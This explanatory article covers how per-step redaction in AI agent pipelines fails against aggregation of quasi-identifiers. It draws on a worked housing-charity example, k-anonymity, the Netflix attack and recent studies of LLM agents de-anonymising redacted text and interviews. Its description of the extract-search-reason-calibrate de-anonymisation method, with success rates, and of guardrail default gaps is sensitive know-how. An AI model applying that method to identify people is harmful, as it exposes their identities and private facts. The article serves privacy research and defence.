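# Redaction in Multi-Step AI Agent Pipelines and Re-identification Through Aggregation

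## What per-step redaction protects and who might see the data

Redaction is the removal of selected text from a document before someone else reads it. Hospitals have long used software to redact medical records, and many companies now redact the text they feed to AI systems. A program called a detector finds names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and the system deletes each one or replaces it with a placeholder. This is easy to understand for a single document, but an AI agent reads many documents in sequence and keeps what it has read available while it works.

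*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agent systems, describes an agent as a language model in a loop that reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats until it finishes. Most of the actions are calls to tools, such as a database or an email program, and some systems have several models that pass messages to one another. This arrangement is an agent pipeline, and a session is everything it does on one task, from the first request to the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a chatbot's only output was its answer, so one filter could check everything. In an agent, personal data also appears in the queries the model writes, the rows that come back, the arguments it passes to tools and the notes it saves. The natural response is per-step redaction, in which the developer runs the filter separately on each input,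 tool result or message, and each run processes only that text.

### Identifiers, linkage and the anonymity set

A direct identifier, such as a full name or passport number, identifies a person by itself. A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that helps to single one out when combined with others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). On a camera feed of a busy street, many people wear black suits and many people walk dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog.

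The distinction grew out of an early failure to protect people in released data. According to 2023 guidance on government datasets from NIST, the US standards institute, agencies in the 1990s at first removed little more than names and Social Security numbers from the files they released. Researchers then identified some of the people from the remaining columns. They used linkage, which means matching a record without a name to a named person through details that two sources share. In NIST's hospital example, someone strips names and patient numbers from a table of test results but leaves the room and time of each visit, so anyone with a second table of rooms, times and names can put the names back. Linkage that identifies a specific real person is called re-identification. Whoever releases the first table usually cannot know whether the second one exists, so NIST prefers not to call such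 data anonymous.

Once a person's name is redacted, their protection depends on how many other people the text could describe. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011) defines anonymity as not being identifiable within a set of subjects, called the anonymity set. Each additional quasi-identifier removes everyone who does not match it from that set, and the person is re-identified when only one candidate remains. *RedactionBench* (2026), a test suite for redaction tools, defines redaction as precise masking of targeted items, as distinct from methods in which a model rewrites the text. Redaction in this strict sense leaves all other text unchanged, so it does not slow re-identification unless the filter also targets quasi-identifiers.

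### One complaint, four tools

In an invented case, a housing charity in a city of 500,000 people uses an assistant to summarise tenants' complaints. The assistant has access to a store of case notes, a calendar, web search and email. A caseworker asks it to summarise an open complaint and draft a reply, and a filter replaces the tenant's name with the placeholder PERSON_1 wherever it occurs. The example assumes that the filter never misses a name, though real filters do.

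The assistant first opens the case notes, which describe PERSON_1 as a hospital nurse on permanent night shifts who cannot sleep because the landlord's builders drill all day. The assistant then checks the calendar for the inspection visit and finds that the charity moved it from a Tuesday evening, when PERSON_1 rehearses with an amateur orchestra. In an email, the tenant explains that there is no reference from an earlier landlord because PERSON_1 moved from abroad this year. Last, the assistant searches the web for the local rules on building noise, and both the query and the resulting council page contain the name of the city.

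Even when the filter at every step has removed all names, the assistant's working text can still describe a night-shift hospital nurse in a known city who arrived from abroad this year and plays in an amateur orchestra. Thousands of people might fit any one of these details, but there may well be only one who fits all four.

The night shifts are the substance of the complaint, so a summary without them would be useless to the caseworker, and leaving them in is not a sign of a careless filter. Engineers who build such filters also keep details of this kind on purpose. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for redacting synthetic résumés just before the text goes to a language model. The researchers kept city and state because these are useful and, "on their own, they do not identify a person", and they kept the employer as well. Three of the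 four designs removed every personal value that the test counted, and all four preserved every term on the list of things to keep. A filter can therefore earn a perfect score while leaving the quasi-identifiers intact, because the test rewards keeping them. Yet the researchers also note that a name with a job title and an employer is often enough to find a person. Judging details "on their own" is reasonable for one line of a résumé, but the charity's assistant always holds more than one line.

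Some filters look for more than names and numbers. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a detector that also looks for combinations of quasi-identifiers. However, its evaluation used a corpus of 1,124 user queries, while in the charity's case the combination forms across four tools.

### Where filters can sit

A developer can filter text at six main points in a pipeline like this one, and the text differs a good deal from point to point.

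| Position | Text the filter receives | In the charity's case |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The caseworker's request | Perhaps the tenant's name; none of the four details |
| Tool results | One result at a time | One detail per result |
| Messages between agents | What one model hands to another | Possibly all four, if one agent gathers the facts and another writes the letter |
| Memory | Notes saved for later steps or later sessions | Whatever the agent kept, perhaps beside notes from other days |
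| Outgoing search queries | The search terms alone | The city, plus any detail the agent adds to sharpen the search |
| Final answer | The finished summary | Whichever details survived the summarising |

A filter on tool results never receives more than one detail at a time. Filters on messages or on the final answer may receive all four together, but a name detector still finds nothing to remove. Moving the filter to either of those points helps only if it also checks for something other than names.

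*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses a slightly longer list of seven channels. It separates tool inputs from tool outputs and adds logs and the files an agent writes, both of which outlast the session. The paper also measures how much leakage a check of the final answer misses. In systems where several agents shared the work, 27.2% of runs leaked protected data in the final answer, while 68.9% leaked it in the answer, in messages between agents or in shared memory. An audit of the answer alone would have missed leaks in 41.7% of all runs, which is three-fifths of the runs that leaked. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, now old, and the paper counts data that one agent passes needlessly to another as a leak even if no outsider ever reads it. The figures are better evidence of how much a check on the answer overlooks than of how often people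 come to harm.

Common software does less by default than the term "per-step" suggests. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of a widely known filtering library, lists five places where a check can run and describes input and output checks as the most common. By default, the personal-data filter in LangChain's *Guardrails*, part of the manual for a popular toolkit for building agents, checks the user's messages but not the model's output or the tool results. Its built-in types cover email addresses, card numbers, web addresses and two kinds of network address, but not people's names. With those settings, the charity would check only the caseworker's request, the one position in the table that contains none of the four details. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes similar limits in OpenAI's own toolkit, where input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output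 checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only on tools the developer has attached them to.

A filter's placement also determines who is kept from seeing the data. LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware* documents a now-deprecated filter that removed personal data from each request to the model company and restored the real values when the model called a tool. LangChain warned that this kept the data only from the model company, since the data might remain in saved state, logs, tool calls and the final output. *PII, PHI Masking*, a manual page for LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many models, describes a setting that masks the data in the logs but sends the original to the model company. A filter can also sit on the network connection. According to *SlotGuard* (2026), a paper on what agents overshare with model companies, such a filter can cover many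 programs at once, but it works on the finished request and cannot readily tell a tool's output from anything else in it.

Even if the charity improved on all these defaults, with a filter at each of the six positions that worked every time, the nurse might not be protected. Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they publish repeatedly. NIST cautions that the leakage accumulated over several releases may be significant even if each release leaks little, and advises agencies to consider earlier disclosures when they answer a new freedom-of-information request. An agent's tool results resemble a series of small releases, all delivered to the same reader within minutes. Whether the filters are enough also depends on who the nurse needs protection from, and against what.

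### The model company, the user and outsiders

The same text can be anonymous to one reader and not to another. The EDPB starts from the principle that whether data is personal depends on the means a particular party is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including information it could get from others. Three parties matter in the charity's case.

The first is the company that runs the model. An agent normally sends the earlier steps along with each new request, so this company receives the whole session, including all four details. The placeholders help to link those details. In the scheme that Yashwant and colleagues recommend, each distinct name gets its own number so that the model can tell people apart, and anyone else who reads the text can do the same. NIST notes that pseudonyms of this kind frequently raise the risk of re-identification. Even if the company never tries to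 identify the nurse, Jathanna points to the risks that a breach, a subpoena or a change of policy can create for text on remote systems. Removing the name does not settle the legal position either. Under the EDPB draft, a firm that processes data on another's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the client's point of view, and the charity knows who the tenant is. If the model company works on the charity's instructions, the text is therefore personal data for that company too, even without the name.

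The agent's own user may be a caseworker who is entitled to know the tenant's name, in which case redaction hides nothing that matters from them. But the charity might also give the assistant to volunteers or a partner organisation, who should learn what the complaint is about but not who made it. They see the final answer and can ask further questions. The EDPB includes friends, neighbours and colleagues among the people who may re-identify someone, because they often have a lot of information to add even when they have little access to the data. A volunteer who plays in the same orchestra as the tenant would not need a second database to identify them. The assistant also makes searching easier for users who don't know the tenant, and the EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time it takes to gather and combine information from public sources.

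Outsiders see the least, but they may see search queries and logs, which a filter on tool results does not cover. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who can watch an agent's outgoing web searches, such as the search provider, a proxy server or a browser extension. This observer sees the queries in order but not the documents, reasoning or final answer. In the paper's example, an agent runs two searches about a grocery chain's online growth in 2020, then a third, on another subject, that contains the figure 15%. No single query reveals the growth figure, but an observer can guess that 15% was the answer to the first two. The charity's assistant might likewise search for noise rules that protect night workers in the city, and a little later for tenancy references for people newly arrived from abroad, giving an observer two details to combine. Gurung and colleagues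 call their setting a stress test, since an observer who catches only some of the queries would learn less. Logs often hold full prompts and responses for debugging, and if the charity publishes or loses them, an outsider could see nearly as much as the model company.

### Being identified and having a fact inferred

Re-identification means identifying the person a text describes. Sensitive inference means working out a private fact about someone, such as an illness, that no one wrote down. The older statistical literature, as NIST reports it, calls the first identity disclosure and the second attribute or inferential disclosure. Suppose the nurse's case notes also include a request for a quick fridge repair because medicine has to stay cold, and one morning a month is kept free in the calendar for a clinic. A caseworker who already knows the nurse's name can now conclude that the nurse has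 a long-term illness, even if the name is redacted. An outsider might identify the nurse from the four details but learn only that there is a quarrel about drilling.

Identification and inference can each lead to the other. The EDPB describes an app whose operator strips all direct identifiers from its users' location records and keeps a 24-hour track for each user. One track stays in the same residential building every night and the same commercial building every working day, so a reader can infer the person's home and workplace and then easily find a name. Inference can also cause harm without identifying anyone's record, and a large anonymity set doesn't prevent this if its members share the sensitive attribute. If ten records match a person and nearly all ten show the same diagnosis, the reader learns the person's probable diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs.

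The EDPB does not treat the statement that green is a popular colour as personal data, even though one may infer from it that a man named Connor likes green, because the inference rests on general knowledge rather than any record about him. Similarly, supposing that the nurse sleeps badly is no breach, because it is general knowledge that night workers often do. The medicine in the fridge, however, comes from this tenant's own file, and a filter that looks for names would miss it.

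## How a few ordinary details single out one person

In the housing charity's case, the filter removed the tenant's name but left in that the tenant is a hospital nurse on permanent nights, arrived from abroad this year and plays in an amateur orchestra. The city has 500,000 residents. The number who fit the description, called the anonymity set, depends on how common each detail is. Suppose 1 resident in 2,000 is a hospital nurse on permanent nights, 1 in 50 arrived from abroad this year and 1 in 100 plays in an amateur orchestra. Then 250 residents are night-shift nurses, 5 of those are also new arrivals, and the expected number who also play in an orchestra is 0.05.

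The tenant fits the description, so the true number of matches is at least one. The 0.05 is roughly the expected number of other residents who fit by coincidence, so there is only about a 5% chance that the description fits anyone else in the city.

Researchers often do this sum in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve a group. Picking one person out of 500,000 takes log2(500,000), or about 18.9 bits. A detail that 1 person in N shares supplies log2(N) bits, so the nurse's job supplies 11.0, the recent arrival 5.6 and the orchestra 6.6. Together they supply a little over 23 bits, about four more than the city requires. A larger population helps little, since a country of 60 million requires only about 7 bits more than the city, and the same three details would leave about six people in the whole country. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives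 a total of 29.7 bits for a US ZIP code (postal code), sex and full date of birth, and fewer than 29 are enough to single out one American.

### Details that go together

Cook warns that he assumed the details were independent, and the calculation for the nurse depends on the same assumption. Multiplying the shares is correct only if new arrivals are as common among night-shift nurses as in the rest of the city. If the local hospitals recruit abroad, perhaps 1 in 5 of those nurses arrived this year. That detail then reduces the 250 nurses to 50 instead of 5, and the orchestra detail reduces them to an expected 0.5. Knowing that the person is a recent arrival gives 2.3 bits of information instead of 5.6, and the chance that somebody else fits rises from 5% to about 39%. A detail adds nothing if the text already implies it, as when a text that mentions a hospital nurse also says that the person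 works in a hospital.

Correlations between details can also shrink the group of people who match. Someone who works every night will struggle to attend evening rehearsals, so orchestra players are probably rarer among these nurses than in the city at large. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, concluded that one has to count combinations in the whole population, because the frequency of each detail alone does not predict how common a combination is. In one of her examples, a Chicago ZIP code made up mostly of a retirement community, fewer than 12 residents were under 65, so an otherwise ordinary age was nearly enough to identify someone.

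### Counting unique people

Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated how many Americans have a combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth that nobody else shares. The census does not publish birth dates, so she used 1990 summary tables that gave the number of residents in each of eight age bands for every ZIP code. She compared each number with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex in that band. For ages 19 to 24, there are 4,380 combinations (365 days × 6 years × 2 sexes). If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents in that band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. Otherwise, she counted none. Her total was 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%. Using town instead of ZIP code gave 53%, and using county gave 18%.

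Her rule overestimates how many people are unique. Some people must share a combination when there are more people than combinations, but people can also share one when there are fewer. If 4,000 young adults fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 40% have one to themselves, yet the rule counts all 4,000 as unique.

*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the count with finer data and a different method. The 2000 census lists the number of males and females of each single year of age in each area. Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year and calculated the expected share of people whose birthday nobody else in their group had, which was 63% for 2000 and 61% for 1990. Golle could not explain the gap with Sweeney's figure but suspected the coarser age data in the 1990 tables. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule probably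 accounts for a good part of it. The 63% estimate is safer to use, though Sweeney's 87% is much better known.

Golle also varied how much of the birth date an attacker knows:

| Known besides sex | Unique within a ZIP code | Unique within a county |
|---|---|---|
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year only | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Removing the day and month from a birth date makes a person much harder to single out. People under 50 who reveal only their sex, ZIP code and year of birth typically share them with about 200 others. But people who are not unique can still be exposed if only a few others share their details. With a full birth date and a county, 14.8% of people are unique, while 43.6% are in a group of five or fewer.

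Making data coarser protects people far less when there are many details about each of them. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. The records gave each person's location by the hour, to the nearest phone antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. When the researchers made the places and times coarser, uniqueness fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution. At that rate, a tenfold loss of detail reduces uniqueness by a factor of only about 1.26.

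The 95% figure does not hold for every population. Using phone data from Shenzhen, China, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points single out nearly 75% of people, and that the share reaches at most about 80% however many points the attacker has. A larger dataset also offers little protection. The lowest estimate of the risk in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* is 22%, compared with the 5% that the UN's humanitarian data centre treats as acceptable.

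### When the data covers only some people

Some statisticians and companies argue that because a released dataset is nearly always incomplete, an attacker who finds one matching record can't be sure it belongs to the right person. Someone else with the same details may be missing from the data. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) measures how much doubt this leaves.

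A Gaussian copula, a type of statistical model, can estimate how common a combination of attributes is from how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated. This accounts for correlation, at least between pairs. If a combination has estimated probability p in a population of n people, the chance that nobody else has it is (1 − p)^(n − 1). The chance that a match is correct is higher, at (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np), because an attacker who faces two people with identical details still picks the right one half the time.

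For the nurse's three details, p = 1 in 10 million and n = 500,000. The tenant then has a 95% probability of being unique, and a match has a 97.5% probability of being correct. If the hospitals recruit abroad, as supposed above, these probabilities fall to 61% and 79%.

Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data, with between 2 and 47 attributes. Even when the model learned from only 1% of the records, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by 4.1 percentage points on average. When the model put a person's chance of being unique above 95%, it was wrong about one time in fifteen. These tests assume that the released records are a random sample, or that the publisher has supplied weights to correct for how the sample differs from the population. The paper's best-known result is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people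 in Massachusetts unique, though the abstract applies this to Americans in general.

In *k-Anonymity* (2002), Sweeney describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and using it to find a prominent politician's records in health insurance data that the state had released without names. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. But the voter list did not include everyone, so the match could have been wrong. Rocher and colleagues estimate that the politician had a 58% chance of being the only person with those three details, and that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the data had also included his number of children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

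### k-anonymity and the details it leaves out

Sweeney's 2002 paper proposes a defence called k-anonymity, which became a standard reference point. A released table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. The publisher achieves this by deleting values or making them coarser, for example by cutting a birth date down to the year or dropping the last digit of a ZIP code. If k is 5, an attacker who knows someone's quasi-identifiers will find at least five matching rows.

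The guarantee depends on Sweeney's stated assumption that the publisher can tell which attributes in the data also appear in outside sources. If the publisher misjudges this, people in the table may be easier to identify than k implies. Sweeney acknowledges that no publisher can always know what each recipient knows, and recommends contracts and policies to cover the remaining risk.

Even a correct list of quasi-identifiers can fail when there are two releases. In one of Sweeney's examples, two released versions of the same medical table each satisfy k-anonymity with k = 2. One version blurs race and ZIP code in some rows, while the other keeps these exact and blurs birth year and sex. An attacker can join the two on the column of medical complaints, which neither version protects, and some rows become unique. Her remedy is to build every later release on the first one, or to treat everything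 already released as a quasi-identifier.

A more basic difficulty for the charity is that one tenant's complaint amounts to a table with one row, so k is always 1. The tenant's protection depends on how many residents of the city fit the text. Sweeney calls protection on that basis k-map, and says the number is extremely difficult for a data holder to determine. The charity would also have to list playing in an orchestra as a quasi-identifier beforehand, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that.

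### The Netflix Prize attack

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, argue that no such list can exist for data about people's tastes and habits, because anything an attacker happens to know about a person can serve as an identifier, and this differs from one target to the next. They tested this on a dataset that Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published in 2006 for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. It contained about 100 million dated film ratings from 480,189 subscribers whose names Netflix had removed. Making such a table k-anonymous is hopeless in practice, because most subscribers had no close match in it, even when the researchers compared only which films people had rated and ignored the scores and dates.

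The attacker starts with a few films that the target has seen, along with rough ratings and dates, and scores every record in the dataset against them. Each known film adds more to a record's score the closer the record's rating and date are to what the attacker believes. The algorithm weights each film by 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it), so a film that 100 people rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. As with bits, a rarer detail counts for more because it does more to identify a person.

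A simpler version of the algorithm scores each record by its worst match, so one wrong detail about the target is enough to rule out the right record. The version the researchers ran on the Netflix data adds up the scores for all the details instead. A date that is two weeks off lowers the correct record's total a little, and a film the target never saw adds nothing to it, but the record can still rank first because of the other details.

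However, some record always scores highest, even when the target is not in the data, and Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers. The algorithm therefore divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result, which the researchers call the eccentricity, is below 1.5, the algorithm reports no match. To check this rule, the researchers ran the attack on a target, deleted the target's record and ran it again. With high probability, the algorithm found the record the first time and reported no match the second time. An attacker who can't settle on one record can still use the scores to draw up a shortlist, with a probability for each candidate.

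Given eight films, two of them wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, the attack singled out 99% of records. Two films with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker needed about 3 more bits of information, down from 19 at the start. Without any dates, six correct films out of eight singled out 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most rated. The researchers note that the information from one film cannot simply be multiplied by the number of films, because the audiences of different films overlap.

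These tests drew the attacker's knowledge from the dataset itself. To test real outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and looked for the same people in the Netflix data. They found two, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored 2 or less. They could not confirm the matches, and they call the result a proof of concept that does not indicate how many IMDb users an attacker could find. Still, gaps of that size are very unlikely to be coincidence, and the matched records revealed apparent political views that the users' public ratings did not. The attack needed ratings already arranged in a table. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models can run the same stages on ordinary prose, so that limit no longer holds.

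### Being unique and being identified

Most of these figures measure how many people are unique, although several of the papers call this "identifying" them. Nobody named the 95% of phone users who were unique. To name one of them, an attacker would need another source that gives that person's name and records some of the same places and times.

The Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their genetic and health data, gives an idea of how much this requirement matters. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers whom Sweeney's team reviewed had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames, while AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney's project page, puts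 the accuracy at 84% to 97%. If the volunteers resembled the general population, Golle's estimate would make about 365 of them unique, over a hundred more than the team could name. The gap is presumably due in large part to public records that did not include everyone.

An attacker could identify the nurse by combining sources, even though there is probably no single register that lists residents by night shifts, date of arrival and hobbies. If the orchestra names its players on its website and a hospital newsletter welcomes the year's new nurses, the nurse's name would appear in both. The charity could roughly estimate how many residents fit the text, but, like the hospital in NIST's example, it cannot know which sources name them. If the orchestra publishes its first list of players next year, a complaint that nobody could match to a person today will become easier to match.

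## How agents re-identify people from redacted text

To identify the nurse who wrote the complaint, somebody has to read it, notice which details are unusual, find public pages that mention them, and compare the people on those pages with the text. Because a complaint is prose and not a table of ratings, this work used to require a person with time and some skill, and few people would spend a day finding out who had complained about drilling. Agents can now read the text and search for matches.

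### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four stages, which follow the outline of the Netflix attack.

In the extract stage, a model reads what a person has written under a pseudonym and condenses it into a profile of their job, places, interests and anything they mentioned in passing. For the tenant, the profile would be the four details that the charity's filter leaves in. An assistant that summarises a complaint does much of this extraction as part of its normal task.

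The search stage compares that profile with every candidate's profile. A program turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and keeps the candidates whose embeddings are closest to that profile's. This works better for making a shortlist than for choosing the final match. In one test on Reddit, the closest candidate was the right one for about 60% of people, and the right one was among the closest 15 for about 80%.

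In the reason stage, a model reads the shortlist and either picks the most likely candidate or declines to pick. In some tests, a more capable and more expensive model then checks that choice. A model that reads the profiles can use details that a similarity score does not capture well. For example, someone who shares the tenant's job and hobby but joined the orchestra ten years ago would score as very similar, yet cannot be the tenant, who arrived from abroad this year.

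The calibrate stage gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only the matches above some threshold. The eccentricity rule served the same purpose in the Netflix attack. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attack identifies correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the precision at the same threshold.

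### People who had linked their own accounts

Such an attack is hard to test because nobody can check a guess about a truly anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues therefore found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and hid their identities again. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses, account handles and the names of projects the user had founded. As with the résumé filters, the researchers judged each detail by itself, so the summaries kept employers, universities, home cities, hobbies and even the names of colleagues, because a web search for any one of these would not lead straight to the user.

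An agent with web search then tried to identify each person, searching and reasoning in a single run. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. (These published counts add up to 337, one short of the total.) Recall was 67% and precision 90%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

In a second test, the researchers worked in the opposite direction and kept the four stages separate to measure what each one added. The attacker began with a named person's LinkedIn profile and looked for that person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. All 987 profiles had a matching account in the pool. As a baseline, the researchers adapted the Netflix algorithm to compare lists of skills, employers, cities and schools.

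| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search stage alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning helps most when the attacker can tolerate few mistakes, raising recall tenfold at 99% precision. The older method's near-zero result needs some qualification, because that algorithm was designed for dated film ratings and was applied here to 332 yes-or-no attributes. It still ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but could not reliably separate those cases from the rest.

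Adding more candidates gave people little protection. The full method identified 68.3% of accounts at 90% precision with 1,000 candidates, and 55.2% with 89,000. Each tenfold increase in candidates lowered the share identified by roughly nine percentage points, consistent with each increase requiring the same amount of additional identifying information, about 3.3 bits.

Both tests used people who had publicly linked a discussion account to their professional identity. Such people have little reason to be careful about what they write, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures probably overstate what an attacker would achieve against someone trying to stay hidden. Results also varied between groups. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, with five wrong answers, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked a Reddit forum about software careers. Many of those people's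 posts were generic once the researchers had removed direct identifiers, which left the agent little to combine.

To avoid relying on people who had linked their accounts, the researchers also split ordinary Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. In one version, each half contained a user's remarks about films in a different set of forums, and the model used only the films, with estimated ratings and dates. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common between the halves and 48.1% for those with ten or more. This method has a bias of its own, because two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that somebody deliberately keeps apart.

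### Netflix, AOL and ChatGPT logs

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether a general-purpose agent could re-identify people in two famous cases of failed anonymisation without a specially written algorithm. In the Netflix case, they drew 1,000 subscribers at random and gave the agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with about half of the scores changed by one star and the dates moved by up to 21 days. The agent could write and run code but could not search the web, and its instructions were only to compare films, scores, dates and general patterns.

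| Ratings known to the attacker | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The classical method's range comes from allowing dates to differ by 14 or 21 days. Since the researchers had moved dates by up to 21 days, the higher figure is the fairer comparison. GPT-5 still does clearly better with two ratings, but the gap nearly closes as the number of ratings grows. Claude 4.5's result with two ratings varied too much between samples (a standard deviation of 19 points) to distinguish it from the classical method's. According to Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 often did not choose among several plausible subscribers, while GPT-5 used small differences in dates and scores to choose one.

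These percentages are not comparable with those of the original attack, because the new pool was about 480 times smaller and every target was certain to be in it. The main finding is that a person with no knowledge of the method can now get its results by asking an agent.

The other case used search histories that AOL, an internet company, published in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. The agent had no list of candidates and had to find them on the open web. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then selected 40 in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests kept recurring. For 10 of the 40, the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could corroborate. In one history, searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and certain kinds of venue each fitted many people, but public records contained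 only one person who fitted them all. Once a history is linked to a name, it also reveals that person's other searches, which may include questions about illness, debt or a family crisis.

The researchers chose the 40 for their rich detail, so ten out of 40 doesn't estimate how many AOL users an agent could find. "Corroborated" means that public evidence agreed with the search history. Nobody asked the ten people, and the matches were confirmed with the same kind of evidence that produced them.

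Ko and colleagues then tested ChatGPT conversations, which are closer to what an agent pipeline handles. From 1,916 sessions they selected 30 that touched on private matters, replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, and gave all 30 to an agent with web search. It identified one person. The agent used location and affiliation to find an institution, the research topic to find a group within it, and the timing of events in the chats, compared with public career histories, to pick out one member. The logs came from the researchers' own group of at most 12 people, so they could check that the named person was a member. An agent searching the whole web would be unlikely to name one of them by chance. The researchers had no record of which user wrote which session, so the check is weaker evidence that this member wrote the conversations.

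### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI program had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had redacted some details. The 125 interviews with scientists have since become the standard test of re-identification on real redacted text. One reason is that the interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, and many of those projects led to publications that name the scientist.

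Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews that mentioned at least one published work and had an agent search for the works. The agent found seven matches with high confidence, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications by hand. Some of the six were theses, which have a single author. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to that list, unless the interview also reveals their role in the work. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In several interviews, no single answer identified the project, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together did.

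Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11, and the researchers rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic record, leaving 9. Ko and colleagues identified six with a different agent. They cannot tell whether these are the same six that Li identified, because none of the teams publishes identities. Each team identified about 5% to 7% of all 125 scientists. The more familiar figures, 6 of 24 and 9 of 33, are shares of only the scientists who had discussed work that an agent could look up.

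Li reported the matches to Anthropic the day after the release and proposed taking the dataset down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then changed the dataset's description to say that the consent covered raw transcripts, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. Participants may have understood the arrangement differently, because the script for the 1,000 interviews with the general workforce assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

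Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and tried to filter out lucky guesses by repetition. They accepted a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four separate runs, with high confidence in at least two. An agent working directly from the transcripts proposed names for 72 interviews, of which 42 passed. An indirect method that never asked the agent to identify anyone added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the dataset. These matches could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake four times. The 30 rejected names show that a single confident answer may be unreliable when nobody can check it.

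Wen and Li therefore also built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write an imaginary interview with each of them, modelled on the Anthropic interviews. They then removed all personal names and other direct identifiers. The five best of the 15 set-ups they tried named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, the answers the model marked as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time.

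In the same test, three of the models identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Switching off search would therefore not have protected those people. Many of them were journalists, filmmakers, company founders and professors, however, and a model is much less likely to have learned anything about a newly arrived nurse.

Wen and Li wrote the interviews from public web pages, so every subject had pages for an agent to find, and they warn against treating their figures as the risk to the general population. Averaged over all set-ups, agents confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. Public indexes tie a professor's institution, subject and publications to one name, while an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast. A nurse has no publications to match, so the orchestra is probably the most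 useful of the four details to a searcher.

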